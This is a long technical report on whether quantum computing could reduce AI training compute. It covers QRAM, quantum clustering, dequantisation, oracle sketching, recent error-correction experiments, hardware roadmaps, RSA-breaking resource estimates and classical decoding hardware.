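The best-known design is the "bucket brigade", which Vittorio Giovannetti, Seth Lloyd and Lorenzo Maccone proposed in 2008. It puts the data at the ends of a branching tree. A tree for eight items has seven switches on three levels, all of which start in a waiting state. The first bit of the address sets the top switch to left or right. The second bit passes through that switch and sets one on the next level, and the third bit passes through both and sets one on the lowest level. A signal then follows the open path to the data and brings back a copy. An address in superposition opens many paths at once, but each path has only three active switches. With a trillion items,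 each path would have 40 active switches out of about a trillion.

Because the waiting switches add little error, the error rate of a lookup grows as a power of log N, where N is the number of items. If that power is 2, a lookup among a trillion items fails about 1,600 times as often as a single switch. Switches that fail once in a million operations would be good enough for an algorithm like HHL, which makes few lookups. Grover's algorithm would need about a million lookups, and so switches that fail less than once in a billion operations. Today's gates fail once in 100 to 1,000 operations.

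Error correction is the usual remedy, but it would remove the design's main benefit because the machine would have to check all N switches continually, including the idle ones. Protecting a trillion switches with a distance-31 surface code would take about 2 × 10^15 physical qubits. In a 2023 critique of QRAM, Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew add that the checking would also require a number of classical processors proportional to N. Those processors could often solve the original problem directly.

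Even without error correction, many of the proposed devices use energy in proportion to N for every lookup. Gundlach and colleagues point out that ordinary computer memory also draws power in proportion to its size, which weakens this objection. They suggest that QRAM might restrict some algorithms to about 2^40 (roughly a trillion) items.

A circuit of ordinary gates can look up data with few qubits and standard error correction. But it goes through all N items for each lookup, which removes the exponential speedup, and a classical computer still has to store the list of gates.

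### Clustering a dataset of 10^13 tokens

Data selection is one of the more promising uses that Gundlach and colleagues found for an exponential speedup. Developers of language models group similar data to find duplicates and choose what to train on. In a 2022 study, researchers used such groups to discard less useful examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and trained models much more efficiently.

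The standard method for grouping data, k-means, places k centres among n data points, each described by d numbers. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Each round takes about n × d × k operations. A quantum version called q-means, published in 2019, takes about k² × d + k^2.5 per round, so its running time hardly depends on n. Q-means needs QRAM and data that fall into clear groups.

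Suppose a developer sorts the 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) in a current training dataset into 1,000 groups and describes each token by 1,000 numbers. One round of sorting takes 10^19 operations on a classical computer and about 10^9 on a quantum computer. This 10^10-fold reduction would let the quantum method break even at the more cautious cost gap of 10^10. At a gap of 10^13, it would cost a thousand times as much as the classical method.

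Gundlach and colleagues use a simpler comparison, n steps against log n. At a gap of 10^13, the break-even size is about 5 × 10^14 points, 50 times the present dataset. They cite a projection that datasets will more than double each year for at least the next few years, and at that rate they would reach the break-even size fairly soon. But developers usually cluster documents rather than tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, the present dataset has only 10^10 points, and the saving in the worked example drops to 10^7.

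None of this includes loading the data. The dataset in the example contains 10^16 numbers (n × d), and each must be loaded into the QRAM at least once. Classical k-means does 1,000 times that many operations per round, or 20,000 times as many over twenty rounds. So even if loading ran at classical speed and everything after it took no time, the quantum method could be at most 20,000 times faster. Without QRAM, a single lookup would take about 10^13 Toffoli gates, or nearly five years at 15 microseconds each.

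A quantum computer would also save little compute, because twenty classical rounds would take only about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of Grok 4's estimated training compute, and one H100 at full speed could do it in under five days. Better data selection might well reduce training compute, but developers can do it without a quantum computer.

### Tang's classical algorithm for recommendations

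Fast loading can help a classical computer too. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, and for a time it was among the best candidates for an exponential speedup in machine learning. The algorithm works on a table with a row for each user and a column for each product. It assumes that a few patterns explain most people's tastes, which makes the table approximately low-rank. Its running time grew with the logarithm of the table's size, while known classical methods had to work through the table itself.

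In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, found a classical algorithm that could match the quantum recommendation algorithm, after setting out to prove that none could. She started with the data structure that the quantum algorithm needs for loading data. Suppose a user's ratings for three products are 3, 4 and 0. The quantum computer loads them as the amplitudes 3/5, 4/5 and 0, and a measurement picks the second product with probability 16/25. The data structure stores running totals of the squared ratings, so a classical computer can use it to pick products with the same probabilities. Tang's algorithm uses this sampling to choose a small number of rows and columns from the ratings table, works out the patterns of taste from them, and draws a recommendation from the result. Like the quantum algorithm's running time, its running time grows only with a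 power of the logarithm of the table's size.

Researchers call this dequantisation. Tang and others soon dequantised algorithms for principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset, and for linear equations with low-rank matrices. Gundlach and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition to Aaronson's four, that the matrix must not be low-rank. The running times of the classical algorithms often grow as high powers of the rank and the required accuracy, so a quantum computer may keep a polynomial advantage. HHL has not been dequantised for sparse matrices of high rank.

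For AI compute, dequantisation means that research on quantum algorithms can pay off as ordinary algorithmic efficiency, without any quantum hardware.

### Building a lookup from random samples

The most serious response to the loading problem came in April 2026 from Zhao and colleagues at Caltech, Google, MIT and the quantum computing company Oratomic. They asked how much memory, rather than time, a quantum computer could save if it read each piece of data and discarded it.

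Their method, quantum oracle sketching, builds a lookup gradually. Suppose there are 1,000 items, each marked yes or no, and an algorithm needs the sign of every "yes" amplitude flipped. The computer receives random items one at a time. Whenever a "yes" item arrives, the computer turns the phase of that item's amplitude by 0.18 degrees. After a million samples, each item has arrived about 1,000 times, so every "yes" amplitude has turned by about 180 degrees, which flips its sign. The computer never stores the list. It needs ten qubits to label the items and a few more to carry out the operations.

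Some items arrive more often than others by chance, which causes errors. For random operations in general, the error after M samples is about N²/M. In Zhao and colleagues' method, it is N/M because each sample changes the amplitude of only one item, so errors on different items don't build on each other.

An algorithm that makes Q lookups with a total error of ε needs about N × Q²/ε samples. Q is squared because each lookup uses a fresh batch of samples and must also be Q times as accurate. With a billion items, 100 lookups and a 10% error, the algorithm needs 10^14 samples, or 100,000 passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this scaling.

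The method gets answers out with "interferometric classical shadows". A classical shadow is a record of randomly chosen measurements on many copies of a quantum state, from which an ordinary computer can later estimate many of the state's properties. Ordinary measurements lose the signs of the amplitudes, but a classifier needs them because the sign of its result decides between the two labels. The interferometric version adds a qubit that makes the solution interfere with a reference state, which preserves the sign. This produces a small classical model that can label any number of new items without the quantum computer. The model doesn't break Holevo's limit, because it holds only enough information to label items that have few nonzero features and are not too close to the borderline between the two labels.

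### What the theorem covers

The classification theorem covers N items with D features each, such as film reviews described by the words they contain. A quantum computer whose size grows only with a power of log D can learn to label new items from roughly N samples. No classical machine with memory below about D^0.99 can do so from the same number of samples, however long it runs. If the data changes over time while the labelling rule stays the same, the number of samples a classical machine below that memory limit needs grows faster than any fixed power of N. Similar theorems cover linear equations and principal component analysis. Unlike the claim that Shor's algorithm outperforms classical ones, these proofs do not rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for classical computers.

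The classical half of the proof relies on a limit to how much information a memory can carry from one block of N samples to the next. In the hardest cases, each useful piece of information is scattered across blocks, so the machine must remember something from one block to use it in the next. M samples make about M/N blocks, and S bits of memory can carry at most S bits between one block and the next. If the task takes Q_C classical lookups, S × M/N must be at least about Q_C. The quantum computer uses about N × Q² samples, so a classical machine limited to the same number needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory.

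For Grover's algorithm, Q_C is about N and Q is about √N, so the minimum is around one bit, and the quadratic speedup is again too small to give a proven saving. Zhao and colleagues instead use Forrelation, a problem about how closely two functions are related. A quantum computer can solve it with a handful of lookups, while a classical one needs nearly N. They then show how to recast Forrelation as a classification task.

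The experiments tested whether the saving might also appear in ordinary data, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in blood cells. Zhao and colleagues calculated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match classical programs that used 10,000 times as much memory, or a million times as much if the programs stored the whole dataset. They solved the classification problems exactly on ordinary computers, without running any quantum circuits, and credited the quantum method with the resulting scores because it provably reaches the same solution given enough samples. In the abstract on Google's website, they say this validates the advantage, but in the paper they more accurately call it evidence.

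The ratios also compare logical qubits with stored numbers. At a ratio of a million, 60 logical qubits correspond to 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at 4 bytes each, which fits easily on a phone. Those 60 logical qubits would take about 115,000 physical qubits at code distance 31.

### Running time and the size of the data

Zhao and colleagues say that reading the data takes up most of the running time. A classical machine with enough memory for the data takes a similar number of steps and may be faster in practice, because its gates are faster.

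An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for 2 × 10^10 numbers. A quantum computer would beat it on memory only for a problem with more features than that, and probably a similar number of items. Picking out one item among that many takes about 34 Toffoli gates, or half a millisecond at 15 microseconds per gate, so a single pass through the data would take about four months. The method needs many passes, and Zhao and colleagues mention a figure of around 10^8 for difficult cases. They warn that worst-case estimates may be far too high, and they left running time out of their experiments for that reason. Many of the operations could also run in parallel, though nobody has yet designed a machine that does this.

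### Whether memory limits AI training in this sense

Zhao and colleagues' theorem is about data that nobody can store, but AI training data is easy to store. At 4 bytes per token, 10^13 tokens take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. AI developers do run short of memory, and Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest models grew 410-fold every two years while memory capacity only doubled. But training a model with a trillion parameters takes perhaps 16 terabytes of fast memory, the amount in 200 H100s, and the largest sites have the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

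Developers struggle more with how fast chips can move numbers between memory and arithmetic units. Oracle sketching would make this worse because it reads the same data many times. The theorem also covers linear methods, not deep networks, although Zhao and colleagues expect similar results for optimisation and differential equations. Oracle sketching is better suited to large scientific instruments. Particle colliders and radio telescopes produce more data than anyone can store, and a quantum computer that kept up with the stream would be at no disadvantage for being slower than a classical chip.

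Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) respond to the April theorem in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*. They point out that the theorem's data does not arrive as independent samples or in a uniformly random order, because the hard cases depend on structured blocks. They prove an exponential saving in memory for data in random order, but only for abstract problems about error-correcting codes. AI developers normally shuffle their training data, and nobody has yet proved such a saving for shuffled data on a machine-learning task. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) applies the same accumulation of small rotations to a different problem, in which requests for answers arrive in the middle of the data.

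Markidis (2026) notes in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* that the quantum state must survive for the whole stream while new data keeps arriving. Cloud quantum computers, however, usually accept a finished circuit, run it and return the result. Markidis therefore collected the samples on a classical computer first and compiled them into circuits, which he tested on a DNA sequence-matching task. The method needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were still too deep for current machines. Compiling in advance also means storing the circuits, so the proven memory saving no longer directly applies.

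### Learning from quantum data

The loading problem disappears when the data is already a quantum state. The 2022 result by Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues on learning from quantum experiments depends on holding two copies of a state at once. A single qubit can be measured to find out whether it is |0⟩ or |1⟩, or whether it is |0⟩ + |1⟩ or |0⟩ − |1⟩, but answering one question destroys that copy's answer to the other. With two copies, a quantum computer can check whether they agree on each question in one joint measurement.

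A system of n qubits has about 4^n questions of this kind. The number of copies needed to estimate the strength of any one answer grows in proportion to n with joint measurements, but exponentially if the experimenter measures each copy separately. The experiments accompanying the proof used up to 40 superconducting qubits.

The advantage is proved, but its uses are in physics and chemistry. Zhao and colleagues, five of whom also worked on the 2022 result, consider such advantages too specialised to have much effect on everyday life.

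## When large error-corrected quantum computers could arrive

Most of the speedups described so far need a fault-tolerant computer that can run billions of operations, and as of October 2026 nobody has one. Developers can store a logical qubit much more reliably than a physical one and perform some gates on logical qubits, but they have run only small complete computations with error correction.

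### Storing a logical qubit

The best published result for storage comes from Quantinuum's Helios, a trapped-ion computer with 98 physical qubits. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used the color code, a relative of the surface code. In each run, they prepared a logical qubit in a known state, checked it for errors 20 times and measured it. They counted the run as a failure if the answer was still wrong after the decoder's corrections.

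| Code distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

In a line fitted to these results, the error rate falls by a factor of about 12 with each step in distance. The measured rates fall 14-fold and then 8-fold, but three failures are too few to tell whether the improvement is slowing. Part of the gain came from a treatment for "leakage", in which an ion slips into an energy level that represents neither 0 nor 1. Laser pulses pushed most leaked ions back, which made the logical qubit four times more reliable at distance 3 and eight times at distance 5.

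Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* puts the comparable error rate for Google's superconducting Willow chip at 772 per million cycles, about 150 times the Helios rate. But Helios is much slower. Its fastest decoders take 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per cycle, which Lavasani and colleagues say is about ten times faster than the machine produces new checks. A cycle therefore takes a few milliseconds, compared with about a microsecond on a superconducting chip.

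Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in the research, called the result a significant milestone in a statement quoted by Live Science. He thinks a larger version could be reliable enough for useful work with fewer than a million physical qubits. Quantinuum's estimate is much lower, at about 30,000 physical qubits for 100 logical ones. That is 300 physical qubits per logical qubit, which corresponds to a color code of distance 13 to 15. If the twelvefold improvement continued to that distance, each logical qubit would fail about 0.2 to 3 times per billion cycles.

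Quantinuum says a competing superconducting machine would need 900,000 physical qubits for the same 100 logical qubits. Google's latest design for breaking encryption gets about 1,400 logical qubits from fewer than a million physical ones, so Quantinuum's estimate probably assumes that superconducting qubits stay about as noisy as they are now. Quantinuum (2026) also warns, in the risk statement attached to its announcement, that the results may not carry over to larger machines or to logical computation.

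### Gates on logical qubits

Running gates on logical qubits is harder than storing information in them. Lavasani and colleagues ran long random sequences of Clifford gates on pairs of logical qubits and found about 70 errors per million two-qubit operations at distance 5, compared with about 950 per million for the same sequences on bare physical qubits. They could not test distance 7, because two logical qubits of that size would need 146 ions and Helios has 98.

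A month earlier, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) tested a more compact code on the same machine. The Helix code stores two logical qubits in 20 ions, not counting the ions that check for errors. It made about 46 errors per million cycles in storage and 280 per million two-qubit Clifford operations. Simulations suggest that moderately better physical gates, which small test devices have already achieved, would lower the error rate to between one in a million and one in a hundred million.

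Neither experiment included the magic states that a useful algorithm needs for its Toffoli or T gates. Berthusen and colleagues plan to make these states in a separate code and transfer them. They tested the link by entangling one surface-code qubit with two Helix qubits, but sent no magic state across it. Lavasani and colleagues also decoded their results after the experiment finished. Decoding afterward works for storage and Clifford gates, but with a T gate the computation can't continue until the decoder has produced its result.

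### Harvard's atoms and IBM's random circuits

The most complete demonstration came in late 2025, when a Harvard-led team combined logical entanglement, magic states and dozens of layers of error correction in one system of 448 neutral atoms. Harvard's *A potential quantum leap* reports that the system's errors fell below the threshold where adding qubits reduces errors further. In a separate experiment, the group kept more than 3,000 atomic qubits running for over two hours by compensating for lost atoms. Dolev Bluvstein, the lead author of the 448-atom study, calls the design "conceptually scalable" but says many technical challenges remain before a machine with millions of qubits can be built.

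IBM's claim attracted more attention. In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had used 70 logical qubits to solve a "classically intractable problem" in about 15 minutes. The problem was to sample from the output of a random circuit. Such sampling has no practical use but is supposed to be very hard for classical computers.

Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan had simulated the circuit in 37 minutes on 256 H100 chips (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). That costs roughly $320 to $640 at rental prices of $2 to $4 an hour per chip. IBM's qubits formed a line, and only neighbours interacted. Each neighbouring pair shared 35 gates, and simulating each gate requires passing only one of two values between the pair. The simulation could therefore move along the line one qubit at a time, storing about 2^35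 numbers at once instead of 2^70.

The IBM and Chicago researchers then joined the ends of the line to make a ring. The revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), describes a circuit with 64 logical qubits on 76 physical ones. Manabe, Gu and Pan are among its authors. Both groups estimate that the ring is beyond the known simulation methods they examined, although Martiel and colleagues expect better methods to appear.

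These logical qubits are much weaker than the one on Helios. The code detects errors without correcting them, so the researchers discarded every run in which it found one and kept about 4 runs in 10,000. Doubling the circuit's length at the same error rate would leave about 1.5 in 10 million, and collecting the same 1,389 samples would take almost a month instead of 14.5 minutes. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone cannot scale indefinitely.

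### Roadmaps to 2030

Developers now describe future machines by how many logical operations they can perform before an error becomes likely. The table shows the main targets for 2028 and 2029. The speeds are rough estimates for operations performed one after another. They are based on today's cycle times for Helios and on Google's assumptions for the other two types of hardware.

| Machine | Target date | Logical qubits | Operations per run | Operations per second (estimate) |
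|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra Libra (neutral atoms) | 2028 | – | 1 million | up to 10,000 |
| QuEra's next machine | 2028–2029 | over 1,000 | 1 billion | up to 10,000 |
| IBM Starling (superconducting) | 2029 | 200 | 100 million | about 67,000 |
| Quantinuum Apollo (trapped ions) | 2029 | hundreds | – | a few hundred |

QuEra (2026) expects its larger machine to have more than 20,000 physical qubits, or about 20 per logical qubit. At 10,000 operations a second, a billion operations in sequence would take 28 hours. Geeky Gadgets' *IBM Targets a 200-Logical-Qubit Processor for 2029 Launch* (2026) reports IBM's target of 200 logical qubits. IBM gave the figure of 100 million operations when it announced Starling in 2025.

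The British company Riverlane makes error-correction systems for other firms' hardware. It expects machines capable of a million operations before 2030, a billion in the early 2030s and a trillion from 2033, according to Techzine's *Riverlane aims to speed up quantum development by years*. Riverlane's date for a billion operations is a few years later than QuEra's.

Developers' roadmaps have been more reliable for physical qubits than for logical ones. In 2020, IBM promised a chip with 1,121 qubits by 2023, and it delivered one in December 2023. But IBM later dropped a plan for a system of more than 4,000 qubits in 2025 and concentrated on smaller, more accurate chips. Quantinuum launched its Helios computer in 2025, as planned. In January 2024, QuEra promised 100 logical qubits in 2026, but it now expects its first fault-tolerant machine in 2028. In 2021, Google set a target of a million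 physical qubits by 2029. Its Willow chip had 105 at the end of 2024, so Google would have to increase the number almost 10,000-fold in five years.

### Assessments by outsiders

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, is checking such plans through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, in which it assesses whether any company can build a machine by 2033 whose results are worth more than it costs to run. Companies first describe a design, then defend a detailed research plan for about a year, and finally let government teams test their hardware. By the end of 2025, DARPA had moved about a dozen companies to the second stage, including IBM, Quantinuum and QuEra. This suggests that its reviewers found the designs plausible, but hardware tests come only in the last stage.

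Expert surveys usually focus on code-breaking. Each year the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, asks quantum specialists when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, within a day. In the 2024 survey, the average estimated probability of this happening within ten years was between 19% and 34%, depending on how the experts' answer ranges are interpreted. These estimates may now be too low, because the survey predates both the 2025 reduction in the resources needed for such an attack and the Helios results.

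### What it would take to break today's encryption

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that factoring one such integer would take 20 million physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google has since reduced the estimate to fewer than a million, running for less than a week, in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025). Both papers make the same hardware assumptions, including a physical error rate of 0.1% and a cycle time of 1 microsecond, so the twentyfold reduction comes entirely from better algorithms and more efficient use of qubits.

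The largest change is in the arithmetic. Shor's algorithm multiplies numbers that are 2,048 bits long, and the 2019 design needed about 6,200 logical qubits to hold them. A number can also be identified by its remainders after division by several small primes. For example, 17 is the only number from 0 to 20 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Gidney's design works with one small remainder at a time and adds its contribution to a short running total of only the leading digits of the answer. The total is slightly wrong, but accurate enough to reveal the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm needs.

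Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher introduced this approach in 2024, but their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion, with 1,399 logical qubits. His design also packs idle logical qubits more densely and uses magic state cultivation, which takes up less of the chip than distillation. The attack takes longer than in the 2019 design because it uses about twice as many Toffoli gates and has fewer places to make magic states.

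Elliptic-curve keys, which protect bitcoin, are an easier target. Google estimated in 2026 that breaking one would take 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates, about one-eightieth of the number for RSA-2048. A design from Oratomic, described in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, needs far fewer physical qubits because it stores many logical qubits in each block.

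In simulations, researchers have made some progress toward acting on individual qubits within such blocks. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Caltech and Oratomic researchers have designed a code that stores 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits. They simulated 15 billion logical operations and found two failures. Nobody has yet built a machine that uses the code.

### Why a code-breaking machine would not speed up AI training

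A quantum computer can break RSA-2048 with a modest number of operations because factoring has a repeating pattern that interference can reveal. The input, a 256-byte number, and the output, one of its factors, are also short. By comparison, the text used to train a large language model takes up about 40 terabytes.

The machine in Gidney's estimate would be very slow at ordinary arithmetic. It would perform 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in a week, or about 11,000 a second. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 200 of these gates, so the machine would take a week to do about 32 million multiplications, which one H100 can do in about 30 nanoseconds.

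The roadmap machines would fall short on AI tasks for the same reason. The quantum method for multiplying two matrices 10,000 wide takes at least 100 million steps, so a machine limited to a billion operations could do this about ten times before an error became likely. An H100 does the same multiplication in about 2 milliseconds. With a cost gap of 10^13, a Grover search breaks even only after 10^13 rounds. Riverlane expects trillion-operation machines from 2033, but even these could complete only a tenth of those rounds if each round took a single operation.

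The first machine to break RSA-2048 would be important evidence that large-scale error correction works and that billions of Toffoli gates can run in sequence. But it would not reduce the computation needed for matrix multiplication or gradient descent, which account for nearly all the compute used in AI training.

### Forecasts for AI tasks

Gundlach and colleagues forecast when quantum computers could become worthwhile for AI by projecting hardware trends. For physical qubit counts, they follow machines near the top of the range instead of the record holders, since some developers have built large chips with poor qubits. For error rates, they follow the trend among the more accurate chips. They then calculate how many physical qubits each logical qubit needs to fail no more than once in 10^18 operations.

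A logical qubit needs about 4,000 physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1% and about 900 at 0.01%, by their formula. The lower error rate also allows a shorter code distance. In the model, these two changes together yield about nine times as many logical operations for the same money, which would shrink the cost gap from 10^13 to about 10^12.

The number of logical qubits is rarely the limit, because most of the algorithms need only about log₂ N for a problem of size N. Clustering a dataset of 5 × 10^14 points, the break-even size for an exponential speedup, would take about 50 logical qubits. At an error rate of 0.1%, that would require about 200,000 physical qubits, well below the number needed to break RSA-2048. This estimate excludes the QRAM that would hold the data.

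For Grover's algorithm, running time matters more. A break-even search would take 16 years at present speeds, and the model's limit is one month. Faster gates shorten each round and also reduce the number of rounds needed to break even, so gates 14 times faster would be enough to meet that limit. At that speed, the break-even search size would be about 5 × 10^23 settings, close to the 10^24 that Gundlach and colleagues give for hyperparameter search. Real searches cover only hundreds of settings, so a date for this crossover is a poor guide to when anyone would use it.

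Changing the one-month limit affected the dates even less than changing the growth in qubit numbers. Another test multiplied the algorithms' running times by factors from 1/1,000 to 10,000, to allow for overhead that the basic formulas leave out. Longer quantum running times delayed the Grover dates considerably, while shorter ones barely brought them forward. The delay is so large because overhead lengthens each quantum round and also increases the number of rounds the search needs to break even. If each round takes 10,000 times longer, the search needs 10,000 times as many rounds, and the total running time is 100 million times longer.

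### Why matrix multiplication stays out of reach until after 2050

In almost every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, quantum computers would break even with classical computers on dense matrix multiplication only after 2050. Faster gates would change this only if their speed improved faster than Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

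At the break-even width of 10^13, the quantum method takes 10^26 steps, or about 160 trillion years at 20,000 operations a second. Faster gates reduce both the break-even width and the time per step, so the running time at break-even falls with the cube of the gate speed. Gates would still have to be about 120,000 times faster to finish the calculation within a month.

Superconducting hardware cannot improve that much, because qubit measurement time limits gates to about 500 times that speed. The price per second of machine time would then have to fall by a further factor of about 4,000. The quantum computer would break even only on matrices about five million wide, 500 times the width of those in today's language models.

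This assumes that AI chips stop improving. If they kept up the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar that Epoch AI estimates, they would do about 14,000 times more work per dollar by 2050, and quantum computers would have to improve by the same factor to keep the gap from growing. Chip progress may well slow before then, but the date would move before 2050 only if chip progress stopped early and quantum hardware kept improving very quickly.

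### A forecast from 2020

Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel made an earlier forecast of this kind in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), which is also the source of Gundlach and colleagues' error-correction formula. Sevilla and Riedel extended the trends in qubit numbers and error rates for superconducting machines. They gave less than a 5% chance that such machines would demonstrate fault-tolerant computation before 2026, even as a proof of concept, and less than a 5% chance that a machine could break RSA-2048 before 2039.

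The first forecast has been fairly accurate so far. By the end of 2025, Google had stored logical qubits below the threshold and tested some other parts of a fault-tolerant machine, but no superconducting computer had run a long error-corrected calculation. Neutral-atom computers, which the forecast did not cover, had got further.

The second forecast now looks too late. Sevilla and Riedel projected hardware progress, but better algorithms have since cut the number of physical qubits needed for the attack by a factor of twenty. QuEra's target for 2028 or 2029 would come within a factor of about seven of the number of operations needed for RSA-2048. Its roadmap may well slip again, but a ten-year delay would be unusual even for this industry.

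Algorithmic improvements could upset the forecasts for AI in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each algorithm's basic scaling will stay the same, which is certain for Grover's algorithm but not for most of the other methods in their survey. But a twentyfold reduction in computation would barely narrow a gap of 10^13, so to make a substantial difference, an improvement would have to change how the required computation grows with problem size.

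### Evidence that would bring the dates forward

A quantum algorithm that exponentially sped up a large part of ordinary training would change the forecasts most. It would have to work for dense networks, return the trained weights and keep its speedup after including the time needed to load data. Such an algorithm could be discovered at any time, because finding it depends on mathematics rather than hardware.

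A working, error-corrected QRAM would matter almost as much. It would let a fairly small quantum computer do clustering and some other kinds of data analysis, perhaps in the early 2030s if the roadmaps prove accurate. A demonstration with a few thousand stored items would be a useful early sign if the memory's error rate and energy use grew slowly with its size.

For hardware, the most informative figure is the number of logical Toffoli gates per second, measured with the decoder running during the computation. A machine that performed a million per second would be about 15 times faster than Google now assumes, and well beyond anything on the roadmaps. Photonic computers are the most likely source of such a jump, though their speed is also the hardest to predict. Lower error rates would help less directly. Gundlach and colleagues find that error rates are falling about twice as fast in trapped-ion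 machines as in superconducting ones, but trapped-ion gates start out about a thousand times slower.

Storage records, such as the one set on Helios, make a code-breaking quantum computer more likely by the mid-2030s. They have little bearing on when quantum computers could become useful for AI, which depends mainly on speed and price.

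## Indirect effects on the demand for AI compute

The indirect effects of quantum computing on AI compute are easier to measure than the direct ones, because some of them have already begun.

### Classical chips for decoding

A quantum computer needs ordinary processors to decode its error checks while it runs. It has to wait for the decoder's answer before it can complete a T gate, and more checks pile up during the wait. If the decoder takes two seconds to process each second's worth of checks, each wait is about twice as long as the last, and after 20 T gates the wait is about a million times longer than the first. *Demonstrating real-time and low-latency quantum error correction with superconducting qubits* (2024) calls this the backlog problem. QuEra lists faster decoding as one of three advances its planned billion-operation machine depends on.

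In December 2026, Quantinuum (2026) announced what it believes is the first universal, fault-tolerant computation guided by real-time GPU decoding. The experiment used its Helios quantum computer and combined two codes, including Bring's code, which stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones but makes decoding harder. At seven points, Helios sent error data to a decoder on Nvidia's Grace Hopper hardware, which pairs a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Each time, the decoder returned a corrected measurement result, which Helios used to choose between two operations, so the computation had 128 possible paths.

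In a separate test, decoding reduced the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. Even at the lower rate, an error becomes likely after about 140 layers, so the main advance was in timing. Each Helios cycle takes a few milliseconds, which leaves a lot of time for decoding.

Faster quantum computers may not use GPUs for decoding. *Real-time decoding of the gross code memory with FPGAs* (2025) explains that sending data to a GPU and starting each calculation cause long delays. Many researchers have therefore turned to custom chips or to FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (2026) describes a neural decoder called Rapids that runs on one FPGA and decodes a distance-19 surface code in under a microsecond per cycle. The real-time version of Google's AlphaQubit 2, which runs on AI chips, can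 take up to a millisecond to return an answer, a hundred times the reaction time in most resource estimates.

Ion and atom machines can tolerate a delay of about a millisecond, according to *Real-time BP decoding of a high-rate QEC code* (2026). *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) favors a GPU for such machines because engineers can replace the decoder in software while codes are still changing. FPGAs would take up too much space and power in very large systems, according to *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025).

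Whichever chips are used for decoding, the amount of hardware looks small. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that decoding for a million physical qubits would draw about 100 kilowatts. That is about 360 server processors at 280 watts each. The largest AI data centre by power, in New Carlisle, draws about 10,000 times as much.

That estimate assumes silicon qubits with a cycle of 15 microseconds and a physical error rate of 0.01%. A superconducting machine would produce checks about 15 times as fast, and an error rate of 0.1% would give the decoder about ten times as many errors to trace. If the work grew in proportion to both, decoding would take about 15 megawatts, or 1.5% of the power at New Carlisle. Dozens of such quantum computers would be needed to match that site's demand.

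Chemistry calculations that combine quantum and classical machines also need processors for other work. The 6,400 nodes in the nitrogen and iron–sulphur experiment were about 4% of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that draws roughly 30 megawatts, so they used little more than one megawatt. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support quantum computing, and its *Introducing cudaq-realtime for programming the Logical QPU* (2026) names several hardware companies that are connecting their machines to Nvidia GPUs. But at these sizes, the sales would add very little to total AI chip sales.

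### Training data from quantum simulations

The OECD post suggests that more accurate simulations may speed up the discovery of materials and drugs. Experiments so far have produced little data that chemists could not get in other ways. National Taiwan University's *vol.63 NewsLetter NOV 2025* (2025) describes an algorithm that ran 13,000 times faster on Google's Willow chip than the best classical method did on a leading supercomputer. Google also used the algorithm to analyse molecules of 15 and 28 atoms, and the results matched those from nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard laboratory technique. The match is a useful check of the method, but the speedup was for a benchmark problem, not the molecules.

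The newsletter quantumpirates reports a stronger claim from the company Algorithmiq, which says no classical method has matched its simulation of an irregular material in eight months. Algorithmiq is releasing its own best classical method so that others can try to beat the result. This is a sensible precaution because classical researchers quickly simulated IBM's first random circuit.

A common test case for larger quantum computers is FeMoco, a cluster of iron and sulphur atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, the estimated number of Toffoli gates needed to simulate it fell from about 50 trillion in 2017 to about 340 million. At 15 microseconds per gate, one run would take 85 minutes, so a machine running all year would produce about 6,000 results.

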